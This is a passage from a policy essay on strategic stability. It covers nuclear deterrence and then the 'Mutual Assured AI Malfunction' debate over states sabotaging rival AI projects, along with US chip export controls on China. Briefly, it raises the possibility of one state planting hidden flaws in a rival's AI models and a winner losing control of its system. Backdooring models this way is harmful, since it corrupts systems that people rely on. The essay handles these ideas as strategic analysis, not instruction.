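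The physicist Leo Szilard took the argument for openness further, suggesting, as Schelling reports in *The Strategy of Conflict*, that a government might want to give foreign spies immunity instead of prosecuting them. A spy's report that no attack is coming is more convincing than an official statement, because the spy works for the side that needs convincing. Rainer Rupp, an East German agent at NATO headquarters, later said he had reported in November 1983 that NATO was not preparing to attack. Szilard's idea has limits. A host government can feed spies false information, and spies who can confirm that nobody is preparing to fire missiles can also find the missiles.

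### New threats to survival

The effect of missile defence on stability depends on what it protects. Suppose each side has 200 single-warhead missiles, B needs to be able to land 50 warheads in retaliation to deter A, and A builds a shield over its cities that can stop 60. If B strikes A's cities first, 140 of its 200 warheads get through. If A first destroys half of B's missiles, B can fire only 100 and 40 get through, which is too few to deter A. The shield is much more useful to A if A attacks first, and B knows this.

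If A puts the same shield over its missiles, the effect is the opposite. Of B's 200 warheads, 140 get through and destroy 70 missiles, so A keeps 130 instead of 100. This gives B less reason to attack, and the shield doesn't help A strike first.

Most studies of nationwide defences have found that they tend to weaken stability. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, judged that first-strike stability was robust at the time, but that nationwide defences on either side would generally erode it. O'Neill found that defences tend to harm stability unless they are very large and suitably designed. In contrast, a Los Alamos report, *Crisis stability of space-based defenses*, finds that interceptors in space increase stability when both sides rely mainly on submarines, because the interceptors help more land-based missiles and aircraft survive a first strike.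 The disagreement is partly about what the interceptors would protect.

Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that nuclear arsenals are becoming vulnerable again because more accurate weapons can destroy hardened forces and better sensors can find hidden ones. Counterforce means targeting an enemy's weapons rather than its cities. In the missile example, if each missile's chance of destroying its target rises from 50% to 80%, an attack by 200 missiles on 200 leaves 40 instead of 100. A balance that looked stable then fails, even though neither side has built more missiles.

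Mobile launchers and submarines are harder to find than silos. But International Security's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a policy brief based on the same article, describes a revolution in remote sensing, and governments now use AI to sort through the images. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* adds that the same changes threaten command systems. This may be more dangerous, because a leader who expects to lose contact with the missiles may give local officers permission to fire them.

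Carr and MacDonald, a physicist and a nuclear engineer at MIT, accepted in an exchange of letters with Lieber and Press that many kinds of technology were improving. But they thought Lieber and Press needed much stronger evidence to show that arms racing had become nearly inevitable. Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues continued the argument in *New Era or New Error?* (2018), published in the same journal as the original article.

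Stability depends heavily on how many surviving weapons it takes to deter an attack. Suppose B has 100 mobile launchers and A has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one. A can expect to destroy 90, leaving ten to fire at A's cities. Sensors that good have ruined B's deterrent if B needs 50 survivors to deter A, but not if a handful is enough. Even with a 99% chance against each launcher, A would have only a 37% chance of destroying all 100. Submarines add to A's difficulty, since no government has publicly shown that it can keep track of all of a rival's submarines at sea.

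Lieber and Press conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal. Avoiding cuts is consistent with Schelling's calculations, because more weapons survive an attack on a larger force. Better counterforce weapons may help the United States if war comes, but they also give a rival more reason to fear an American first strike and to ready its own missiles to launch on shorter notice.

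Conventional weapons can now damage some nuclear forces. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine launched small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases and hit bombers in Russia's nuclear forces. Radars built to detect missiles were no help against the drones. A government may be more willing to attack nuclear forces with conventional weapons than with nuclear ones, and the victim may not know whether it is facing a limited raid or the start of a larger attack.

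The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would stay within the limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the treaty expired without a formal replacement.

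Both sides could still retaliate after that day, since both have missile submarines. The greater loss is information about warheads. Satellite images show how many silos there are, but not how many warheads each missile carries. American land-based missiles carry one warhead each but could carry more. In Canavan's example, going from one warhead per missile to three cut the stability index by more than half. If Russian planners cannot check how many warheads are loaded, they may assume the higher number.

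Informal restraint could replace part of the treaty. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, Schelling pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing nuclear weapons for a time without signing anything. Each held back because it expected the other to resume testing if it did. He thought that such understandings needed simple limits. Each side can recognise a complete halt to testing, but may dispute a rule that allows only some tests. A ceiling on deployed warheads is simple to state but hard to verify without inspectors.

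China's growing arsenal makes any limit harder to agree on. Suppose three rivals have 200 single-warhead missiles each, and each wants 50 survivors for each of the other two, or 100 in all. If two attack the third together, they can fire two missiles at each of its 200, which leaves it with 50. For each country to keep 100 after such an attack, all three would need 400 missiles each. But if only one builds up to 400, the other two have more to fear.

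### When no force could survive

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a "safe first strike". He imagines a technology that would let a state destroy its rival's forces at little risk to itself, with no way for the rival to protect a retaliatory force. If both sides had it, even leaders who wanted peace would have to worry about who would use it first. Suppose a state loses nothing if neither side attacks, 1 if only it attacks, 50 if both attack and 100 if only its rival attacks. It then expects to lose less by attacking if it thinks there is more than about a 2% chance that its rival will attack.

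More missiles would not help in such a world, because they would not survive either. A promise not to attack would not help, because the victim could not punish a state that broke it. Bostrom concludes that a world with such technologies would need much stronger global governance, meaning an authority able to prevent these attacks. The late 1940s are somewhat reassuring. The United States alone had nuclear weapons until 1949, and it did not start a preventive war, although some prominent people urged one. But it had few bombs at first, and its leaders did not have to fear that a rival might use the same weapon the next day.

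### The conditions

| Condition | How to test it | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Enough weapons survive a surprise attack | Count the survivors of the worst plausible attack | Several warheads per missile, better accuracy and tracking |
| Orders reach the survivors | Check that command works without the capital | Attacks on communications |
| Surviving weapons reach their targets | Subtract what enemy defences would stop | Nationwide missile defence |
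| Leaders can wait for confirmation | Ask whether forces must launch on warning | Vulnerable missiles, short flight times |
| Each side can show that it is not attacking | Check that inspectors and direct lines are in place | Secrecy, or inspection that reveals targets |
| Allies are safe without a threat of nuclear first use | Compare conventional forces | A local balance that favours the rival |
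| Each side expects a tolerable future without war | Compare the likely results of waiting and fighting | Growing pressure with no way to end it |

The last condition matters most to a sanctioned state. Suppose A's forces are completely safe, and B's leaders would count either A's retaliation or their own fall from power as a loss of 1,000. If they think sanctions have a 90% chance of bringing them down, their expected loss from waiting is 900. An attack with a 15% chance of frightening A into a settlement and an 85% chance of bringing retaliation has an expected loss of 850, so they attack.

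If B's leaders think they have a 20% chance of losing power, their expected loss from waiting is only 200, and they attack only if they think the attack is more than 80% likely to succeed. A can reduce their fear of losing power without lifting the whole embargo, for example by allowing trade in food and fuel and by offering relief on terms they could accept without being overthrown.

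## Sabotage between states racing for advanced AI

A sanctioned government may attack because it expects to be ruined if it stays at peace. Some strategists think any great power that falls behind in advanced AI could come to expect the same. They have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match human performance on a wide variety of tasks, and superintelligence, which would far exceed it on nearly all of them. If only one state had superintelligence, its rivals might doubt that their armies, or even their nuclear weapons, could still protect them.

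In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published "Superintelligence Strategy". The paper described Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which rivals sabotage the AI projects of any state that makes a bid for AI dominance. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which each superpower could destroy the other even after a surprise attack. The three expected great powers to threaten such sabotage anyway, and they wanted governments to organise the threat so that it kept the peace.

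### The argument for MAIM

The argument starts from the claim that a large lead in AI would threaten other states' survival. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) describe the most likely route to such a lead as an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and so produce better AI researchers. Suppose state A is six months ahead of state B, a modest lead at the usual pace of research. If automated research lets A do ten years' work in one, that lead becomes equivalent to five years of ordinary progress. A might use it to design missile defences or cyberweapons that B cannot match. A could promise never to use these against B, but B could not enforce that promise. B would also be in danger if A lost control of its AI system.

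The argument also assumes that B can see the lead coming and stop it. The most advanced AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that their owners cannot easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax enough for a capable intelligence service to learn what they are doing. A few firms supply the best chips, and a powerful state could block that supply for months or years. If A's leaders know this, they will expect sabotage and will not try to gain the lead.

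The proposed responses form an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe steps. B would begin with espionage and covert interference with training runs, the long computations that produce a new AI model. It could then move to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligence, points out that the final step could be attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with milder steps gives A a chance to back down.

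Hendrycks and his co-authors also wanted rivals to discuss which projects they would not tolerate, let each other verify what their data centres were doing, and build them far from cities. They advised against protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals would see it as an escalation.

### How much a lead would matter

If a lead in AI brings only a modest advantage, a trailing state has little reason to risk a war over it. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the leader would dominate the world. They note that AI improved without a sudden jump between 2022 and 2025, and that China stayed roughly six months behind the United States. A trailing state might also steal the leader's model, which is a computer file, or protect its nuclear forces well enough that it could still retaliate, whatever the leader invents.

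In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields. Even a brilliant system would have to wait for people to test its discoveries and factories to make its designs.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, comes to a similar view from a different starting point. It assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting whether it will arrive, and examines what would follow for the United States and China. It finds that neither country would automatically become dominant by building AGI. The country would still have to turn the technology into wealth, military strength and influence more efficiently than it could by other means, and it might fail. The report also finds that AGI is becoming a higher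 priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI research as it does Silicon Valley's.

Both sides agree that the size of the gap matters more than how advanced the leader is. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM accepted that a small, steady gap would give neither country much reason to sabotage the other. But a few months' lead could become a large gap in capability if research sped up. In the example above, A's six-month lead equals five years of ordinary research if AI makes research ten times as fast, but only one year if it makes research twice as fast, and nobody yet knows which speedup is closer to the truth.

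B's leaders will act on their beliefs about this, which may be wrong. Mazarr accepts that governments which expect a sudden, decisive lead might attack even if no such lead is coming. He thinks the gradual pace of progress will be obvious enough to calm them. That is plausible while progress stays gradual, but the absence of a sudden jump so far will not do much to reassure leaders who fear one.

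### Closer to preventive attack than to retaliation

Under nuclear deterrence, B doesn't attack A's missiles but threatens to punish A if it uses them, whereas under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), B sabotages A's AI project before A has used the AI.

| | Nuclear retaliation | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | A nuclear attack | Signs that a rival is nearing a decisive lead |
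| When it comes | After the attack | Before the rival can use its system |
| What it does | Punishes the attacker | Removes or delays the capability |
| What it depends on | Forces that survive a first strike | AI projects that stay exposed to attack |
| What an error leads to | Nuclear war | An attack on a harmless project, and perhaps a war |

Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and think it answers some of their critics. Wildeford and Delaney had objected that an AI attack might be hard to trace and that a victim might be unable to strike back. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, so B does not need to know who attacked it. A's leaders can also fear sabotage without knowing which rival would carry it out.

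They call the policy preemption and compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But the sabotage would be preventive, because B would be acting on the expectation that it would be much weaker once A's project succeeded, not that A would attack soon. Under the condition for preventive war, B gains by attacking if the power it expects to lose is worth more than what the fighting would destroy. Superintelligence could make that loss of power unusually large, but a nuclear war would also be unusually destructive. MAIM relies on sabotage doing far less damage than a war.

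Sabotaging a rival's AI program would be harder than the comparison with Iran suggests. Iran had no nuclear weapons, while the United States and China could each retaliate with them. Even against Iran, one round of bombing was not enough, and a second war followed within nine months.

### Whether the threat would make a state stop

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, all then at RAND, objected in "Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage" that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI programme as by having rivals destroy it. If so, the threat of sabotage gives the state no reason to stop.

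The compliance condition shows why. It weighs the extra risk of punishment from defying against the cost of giving in. Suppose A's AI programme is worth 100, and B is 90% likely to destroy it if A carries on. A would lose 100 for certain by stopping but expects to lose only 90 by carrying on, so it carries on.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that B could limit its threat of sabotage to an especially dangerous method, such as an intelligence recursion, instead of demanding that A end the whole programme. Suppose that A would give up 30 of the 100 by avoiding this method. If B is 60% likely to destroy the programme when A uses the method, and 10% likely to attack by mistake when A does not, using it adds 50 percentage points of risk. That is an expected loss of 50, which is more than the 30 A would give up, so A complies. MAIM therefore has a better chance of limiting how states build advanced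 AI than of stopping them from building it.

Hendrycks and Khoja also think sabotage would be useful against a state that refused to stop, because that state would have to spend heavily on protection and would have less left for research. If it still refused to negotiate, its rivals would learn more about its intentions. This may be true, but a policy that slows a determined rival and reveals its intentions is a form of containment, which is weaker than the deterrence implied by the name MAIM.

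### What a rival can see

The figures of 60% and 10% depend on how well B can see what A is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that both countries would often misjudge each other's work. B could miss a recursion and let A gain its lead, or mistake harmless work for one and attack for no reason. Arnold gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud-computing service.

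Both errors weaken deterrence. Suppose poor intelligence lowers the chance that B attacks a real recursion from 60% to 50%, and raises the chance that it attacks a harmless project from 10% to 30%. Using the dangerous method now adds only 20 percentage points to A's risk of being attacked. If an attack would cause A a loss of 100, the added expected loss is 20, which is less than the 30 A would give up by not using the method. A therefore uses it, partly because it would still face a 30% chance of attack if it didn't.

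Satellites can find data centres, and customs records can reveal some purchases of chips, but Arnold thinks these are poor guides to progress, since a new algorithm can matter as much as a new data centre. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had developed with far less money and equipment than American companies used for their leading models. Senior American officials said it had surprised them. Intelligence agencies would also have to watch many laboratories at once, and a breakthrough might take only weeks.

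Better spying would help, but an agent who can report how close a laboratory is to superintelligence may also be able to steal its methods, so the laboratory's government cannot safely tolerate the spying. The government may also put out false information to hide the laboratory's progress. Kistiakowsky had much the same worry about arms inspectors in 1958.

MIRI's essay focuses on the red line, the act that would trigger sabotage. For deterrence to work, a state must be unable to reach the forbidden goal without crossing the line, and its rivals must be able to see it cross. An intelligence recursion makes a poor red line because it comes too late. Companies may also approach it gradually, with AI doing a little more of the research each month, so that no single month's change justifies an attack. A model trained to write ordinary software may turn out to be good at AI research, and engineers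 can improve it further after training. Developers cannot always predict these abilities, and foreign governments know less about the models than developers do.

Inspections could make the line easier to see. Hendrycks and his co-authors thought the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI calls this circular, because B needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. B could avoid this by threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI work, but that coercion would be wider and more dangerous.

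Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most forecasts, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to notice. They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the United States could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the country's power grid. Rivals could also use mild sabotage to warn A that it had gone too far.

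The cyberattack example is weaker than it looks. No one can be sure that any rival ever wanted to take down the grid. A government can also wait to see how bad a blackout is before it responds, while MAIM requires it to judge a danger that has not yet appeared. Using mild sabotage to send a message has some promise, provided the targeted state can tell it from an accident or ordinary hacking.

MIRI would move the red line back to activities that are easier to see, such as making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. Rivals would have more time to respond, but each state would have to give up more. If A had to sacrifice 80 of its 100 rather than 30, the earlier threat would no longer be enough. Earlier red lines therefore need stronger threats or some reward for complying, and the essay suggests studying agreements to share the benefits of AI.

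### How much delay sabotage would buy

The MAIM calculation has assumed that sabotage destroys the whole programme. If A loses only 40 out of 100, then even with good intelligence its expected loss is 50% of 40, or 20. That is less than the 30 it gains from the dangerous method, so A accepts the risk. MIRI's essay argues that sabotage would probably not do lasting damage. Engineers monitor training runs closely and can restore an earlier saved version if someone corrupts one. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games about superintelligence that the essay recounts first-hand, the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other, which slowed both but stopped neither. A few games are weak evidence, especially since the players risked nothing.

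Physical attacks would do more damage, but a growing industry can replace what it loses. Suppose A has 100 units of computing power and will steadily install another 150 over the next year and 250 the year after. An attack destroys 80 of the 100. A is back at 100 after about six months and reaches 250 about four months later than planned. The delay would be much longer if B also stopped the factories that make new chips, but if those factories are in a third country, B would be attacking that country too.

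Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think A would find it just as hard to protect its data centres, since hardening them would take time and money that A needs for the race. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* raises the possibility that B could plant hidden flaws in A's models, or merely claim to have done so. A might then be afraid to trust its own AI with military decisions.

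Even a successful delay may not bring stability. If state A leads state B by six months and B's sabotage sets A back by a year, B then leads by six months. A now has the same reason to attack B's project that B had to attack A's. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* finds this mutual incentive to sabotage in its simplest game between the United States and China. Both countries' economies grow fastest if they cooperate, but whatever one country does, the other does better by sabotaging it.

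Suppose each country gains 10 if neither sabotages the other and 4 if both do. If only one does, it gains 12 and its victim gains 2. Each country then does better by sabotaging, whatever its rival does, because it gains 12 instead of 10 if the rival holds back and 4 instead of 2 if the rival sabotages. Both therefore sabotage and end up with 4. If the game is repeated many times, fear of reprisals can make restraint worthwhile, but only if each country can tell when the other has sabotaged it.

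### The strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

The 2026 war with Iran provided some evidence of what physical attacks can do. Early on 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud-computing company. Another drone landed near a third AWS site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) linked the strikes to Iran's retaliation but did not establish whether Iran had targeted the data centres deliberately.

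The damage was much worse than the first reports suggested. SunStar's *Amazon cloud hubs in UAE damaged in drone strikes* (2026) reported on 2 March that about a dozen core services were affected, some of them used by banks, and that restoring them would take at least a day. In April a disruption at a second cluster of data centres made the whole Bahrain region unavailable. In mid-September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS said it could not restore Bahrain or one of its three clusters in the Emirates, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain, one UAE cloud data* (2026). AWS was still working on the other two and expected no further news about Bahrain until early 2027.

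AWS had spread its services over several clusters so that one could fail without stopping the rest, but the attacks damaged more than one cluster at a time. This supports the claim that large data centres are hard to defend and slow to repair. But Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* reports that most customers in the Emirates were able to resume work in other regions from backups or copied data. In Bahrain, most customers had moved before the region failed, and AWS could not recover what the others had left there.

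An AI company might also resume work from a copy of its model, but it would have more trouble replacing the chips. A bank needs little computing power and can rent it anywhere, while a company training the largest models may need more than any other site can spare. The Gulf strikes therefore probably understate how much a similar attack would disrupt a training run. They also make such an attack look easier than it would be between great powers. The data centres were in small states close to Iran. Iran was also already at war, so it did not have to fear that hitting them would start a war.

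### The risk of escalation

B also has to consider how A would respond. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy left open the option of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on American soil would be even more dangerous. China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

Suppose B thinks A's project has a 50% chance of making A dominant. B counts dominance by A as a loss of 200 and nuclear war as a loss of 1,000, so its expected loss from doing nothing is 100. A cyberattack with a 10% chance of stopping the project is worthwhile only if its chance of starting a nuclear war is below about 1%. For a missile strike with a 60% chance of stopping the project, the limit is about 6%.

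B might reasonably put the real risks at 0.5% for the cyberattack and 15% for the missiles. It would then launch only the cyberattack. A can work this out too, so it has little reason to fear the missiles, the only kind of attack that would hurt it badly. If B thought dominance by A was nearly as bad as nuclear war, it would accept a much greater risk, which is why the debate over how much a lead would matter is important.

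Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr were more worried about mistakes, and feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each side would study the other's AI work "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and neither would know exactly when the danger had become too great to tolerate. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race creates these dangers whether or not governments adopt MAIM. A state such as Russia, whose own AI industry is weak, might turn to preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' best models. Hendrycks and Khoja think an attack would be less likely if governments agreed on steps and talked regularly than if they were left to improvise while frightened.

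This reply is convincing about talks and agreed steps, which would be useful under any policy, but less so about the threat itself. If many officials do not yet see a rival's data centre as a danger to their country's survival, a doctrine of preparing to attack it may create some of the fear that the doctrine is meant to manage.

Delaney has tried to quantify the prediction that China would stop the United States from developing superintelligence alone. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to be nearly powerless if only the United States has superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The product is about 25%, which he presents as the chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months.

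By his own definitions, however, the first two steps are enough for a six-month delay, so the chance of that delay is 42%. The 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down. These figures rest on one analyst's judgements. If each of the three probabilities is ten percentage points lower, the 25% falls to 15%, and if each is ten points higher, it rises to 39%. In most of the cases that make up the 42%, deterrence has failed, because China has had to attack.

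### What would count as a second strike

A state with an AI project could try to deter sabotage the way nuclear powers deter attack, by promising severe retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney describe this as an alternative that the United States could choose. But it undermines MAIM, because the more credible the state's threat to retaliate is, the less credible a rival's threat to sabotage its project becomes.

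A could also make sure that its AI project survives an attack by keeping copies of its models and spreading its chips over many sites, much as states protect missiles by hiding them in submarines. B can tolerate hidden missiles because they do no harm until A fires them, but a hidden AI project keeps improving. If B fears what the project will eventually produce, B becomes more afraid as the project becomes harder to destroy.

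B's own nuclear forces are the closest thing to a stabilising second strike. B fears A's project because superintelligence might one day let A disarm B. Delaney thinks this would be very difficult, since a state can keep its nuclear command system off outside networks. He also thinks even an ingenious attack would probably leave B with dozens of warheads. If B is confident of that, it can let A take the lead in AI without fearing for its survival. B may still lose wealth and influence, but these are poor reasons to start a nuclear war.

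Arnold fears that each side would conclude that it must attack first because the other is about to. This incentive is weaker than between two vulnerable missile forces, because destroying a rival's data centres, unlike destroying its missiles, leaves its missiles and hackers able to retaliate. Attacking first would help B keep up in the race but would not protect B's own data centres. The incentive would grow if AI systems came to run most of each side's cyberattacks and defences, because an attack on the data centres would then also disarm the enemy. Mazarr adds that a state which reached superintelligence before its rivals could act might be able to block their sabotage altogether. That possibility gives A a reason to hurry and B a reason to attack early.

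### Resilience or vulnerability

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, use the Cold War as a model for a different policy. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient, so that an attack on it would achieve little, and to develop ways to counter the new military capabilities that AI may give its adversaries. Their goal is for the United States to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep its leaders' options open, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

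Mazarr's proposal is similar but adds a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would keep investing enough to avoid falling far behind, gather as much intelligence as it could about the other's progress, and protect its AI industry by dispersing, hiding and defending it. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War because it needs both sides to stay able to wreck each other's projects, whereas peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to disarm the other.

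Hendrycks and Khoja draw the opposite conclusion about protection. They think a race between hidden and heavily defended projects would cause panic, because neither side could see or stop what it feared. According to Delaney, a government that favours MAIM would build its data centres in remote places and avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could watch its projects and, if necessary, disable them without killing many people. A government that would rather race would harden its data centres, prepare to train models across many sites, and try to convince China that there was no plan to crush it.

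The two halves of the Rideout strategy affect a rival differently. If A develops defences against AI-enabled weapons, it has less to fear from B's progress and less reason to attack, and B loses little unless those defences also block its nuclear retaliation. If A only protects its data centres, B's sabotage becomes less useful, but B still fears A's progress. B may also decide to act before the protection is finished. If sabotage would delay A by two years now but by only three months once A has moved its chips into hardened sites, the move shifts power towards A and gives B a reason to act first. The promise not to attack that Mazarr proposes might help during this period, although he admits that the two governments do not trust each other enough to rely on promises alone. Hiding data centres also makes it harder for each side to gather the intelligence that he thinks would reassure them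 both.

Resilience does not give anyone more time to make AI safe, either. Some supporters of MAIM want to slow the race because they fear that the winner will lose control of its system. Delaney points out that the choice depends on how likely that loss of control is, how bad a nuclear war would be, and how much better or worse the world would be if China kept a large share of power. People who agree on how deterrence works can still want opposite policies if they disagree about these questions.

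CNAS recommends some measures for the United States that fit either approach: tracking the inputs to AGI and the abilities of leading systems, opening diplomatic channels about AI with China and allies, and preparing to copy or steal AGI if China builds it first. Theft would narrow the gap without destroying anything, but China might still see it as an attack.

CNAS also recommends that officials use a scenario exercise to explore when and how Washington might intervene to stop China from building AGI. The recommendation is only to study intervention, and the exercise might well persuade officials that intervening would fail or lead to war. But if Beijing learned of the exercise, Chinese officials would have to judge whether Washington was studying intervention or planning it. In May 2026 the two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing and told their representatives to set up a channel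 for further talks, which Chinese officials could use to ask about such an exercise.

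## Chip export controls as sanctions on a rival AI power

The United States already slows China's AI industry without sabotaging it, by restricting sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them. China is therefore under sanctions, and it can also strike by surprise. In 2024, American security agencies said that Chinese state hackers had broken into the networks of American power, water and transport systems to be able to disrupt those systems in a crisis. Chinese forces have also repeatedly practised surrounding Taiwan, and an exercise could turn into a blockade with little warning. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so an attack there would cut off the supply that American AI companies depend on.

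### What the controls cover

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China to slow its military modernisation. A year later it added less capable chips and more kinds of tools to the restrictions. It also extended licensing requirements to 43 countries, partly to stop Chinese buyers from importing through them, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

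The most important tools are lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML makes most of them. Since 2019 the Netherlands has barred ASML from selling China its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, and since 2023 from selling it the best of its older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would stop sales of most other DUV machines and the servicing of many already in China, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026). In early December 2026 Congress was still deciding whether to attach the bill to the annual defence bill.

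The US has both tightened and loosened its rules on finished chips. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let the American company Nvidia sell its H200 AI chip to China. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) places the H200 roughly 18 months behind Nvidia's best chip. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the US government took a 25% tariff.

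Beijing then blocked many of the sales that Washington had allowed. By November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China. Nvidia still sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips in the quarter that ended in October. In November it said it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason.

The newest American rule, in force since 19 November 2026, restricts the computing power that Chinese companies can rent from data centres abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give such a company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand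 and Brazil, and makes it harder for foreign factories to produce advanced chips to Chinese designs. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

Some restricted chips still reach China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December that he believed smugglers were bringing in computers that contain them (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He added in his written testimony that no company can stop this alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

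### What they have done to the gap

The controls have clearly limited China's computing power. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* finds that the controls keep the total capacity of China's AI data centres well below America's, and that leading Chinese developers repeatedly call the shortage a core constraint. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, makes AI processors on DUV machines, but industry insiders think that only about 40% of the chips on each wafer work, compared with the usual 80%. At that yield, SMIC has to process twice as many wafers to get the same number of working chips.

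The effect on AI models is much harder to establish. Wildeford and Delaney put China roughly six months behind the United States between 2022 and 2025. A steady gap could mean that the controls did little, or that they stopped China from catching up. Chinese developers also make up for missing chips by distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) describes unauthorised distillation of American models as a way around the controls. Rhodium Group expected that within months China would match Mythos, an American model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws.

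A developer that trains its models on the answers of the leader's models can stay close behind but will find it hard to get ahead that way. The controls may therefore do more to stop China from taking the lead than to widen the gap. This effect would not be visible in a measured gap of six months.

### Controls as containment

If American leaders expected China to overtake them in AI, they might consider sabotage or force. CNAS has urged officials to rehearse the decision to intervene. In McCormack and Pascoe's model, sanctions that slow a rival's rise remove this motive for attacking, so chip export controls could make an American attack less likely.

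The controls' best-known advocates make the narrower case that the controls help the US keep its lead. Janet Egan and Michelle Nie of CNAS argue that limits on chips restrict what China can buy today, while limits on chipmaking tools restrict its production for years. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks China will build its own chip industry whatever Washington does, and that selling it chips in the meantime only helps it. Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagrees. He says sales would keep China dependent on American technology, while a ban would push Chinese companies to develop competing chips (*Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, Korea Times, 2026). Both men have money at stake, since Nvidia wants the customers and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

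David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, thinks that Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their circuits any further with the tools they have. But Bernstein also estimates, as Hindustan Times reports, that Chinese toolmakers held more than a quarter of their home market in 2026, up from less than 10% in 2021. If their share keeps growing, the controls will have delayed China's rise rather than prevented it, and American fears of it will return.

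It is also unclear how secure a lead American leaders need before they stop worrying. They tightened the controls in November 2026 while still ahead, perhaps only to close a loophole, but the move gives Beijing little reason to think that staying behind will bring it any relief.

### Controls as a closing window

The same controls could give China a reason to act early if its leaders expect to fall permanently behind. That expectation depends largely on how long they think the chip shortage will last.

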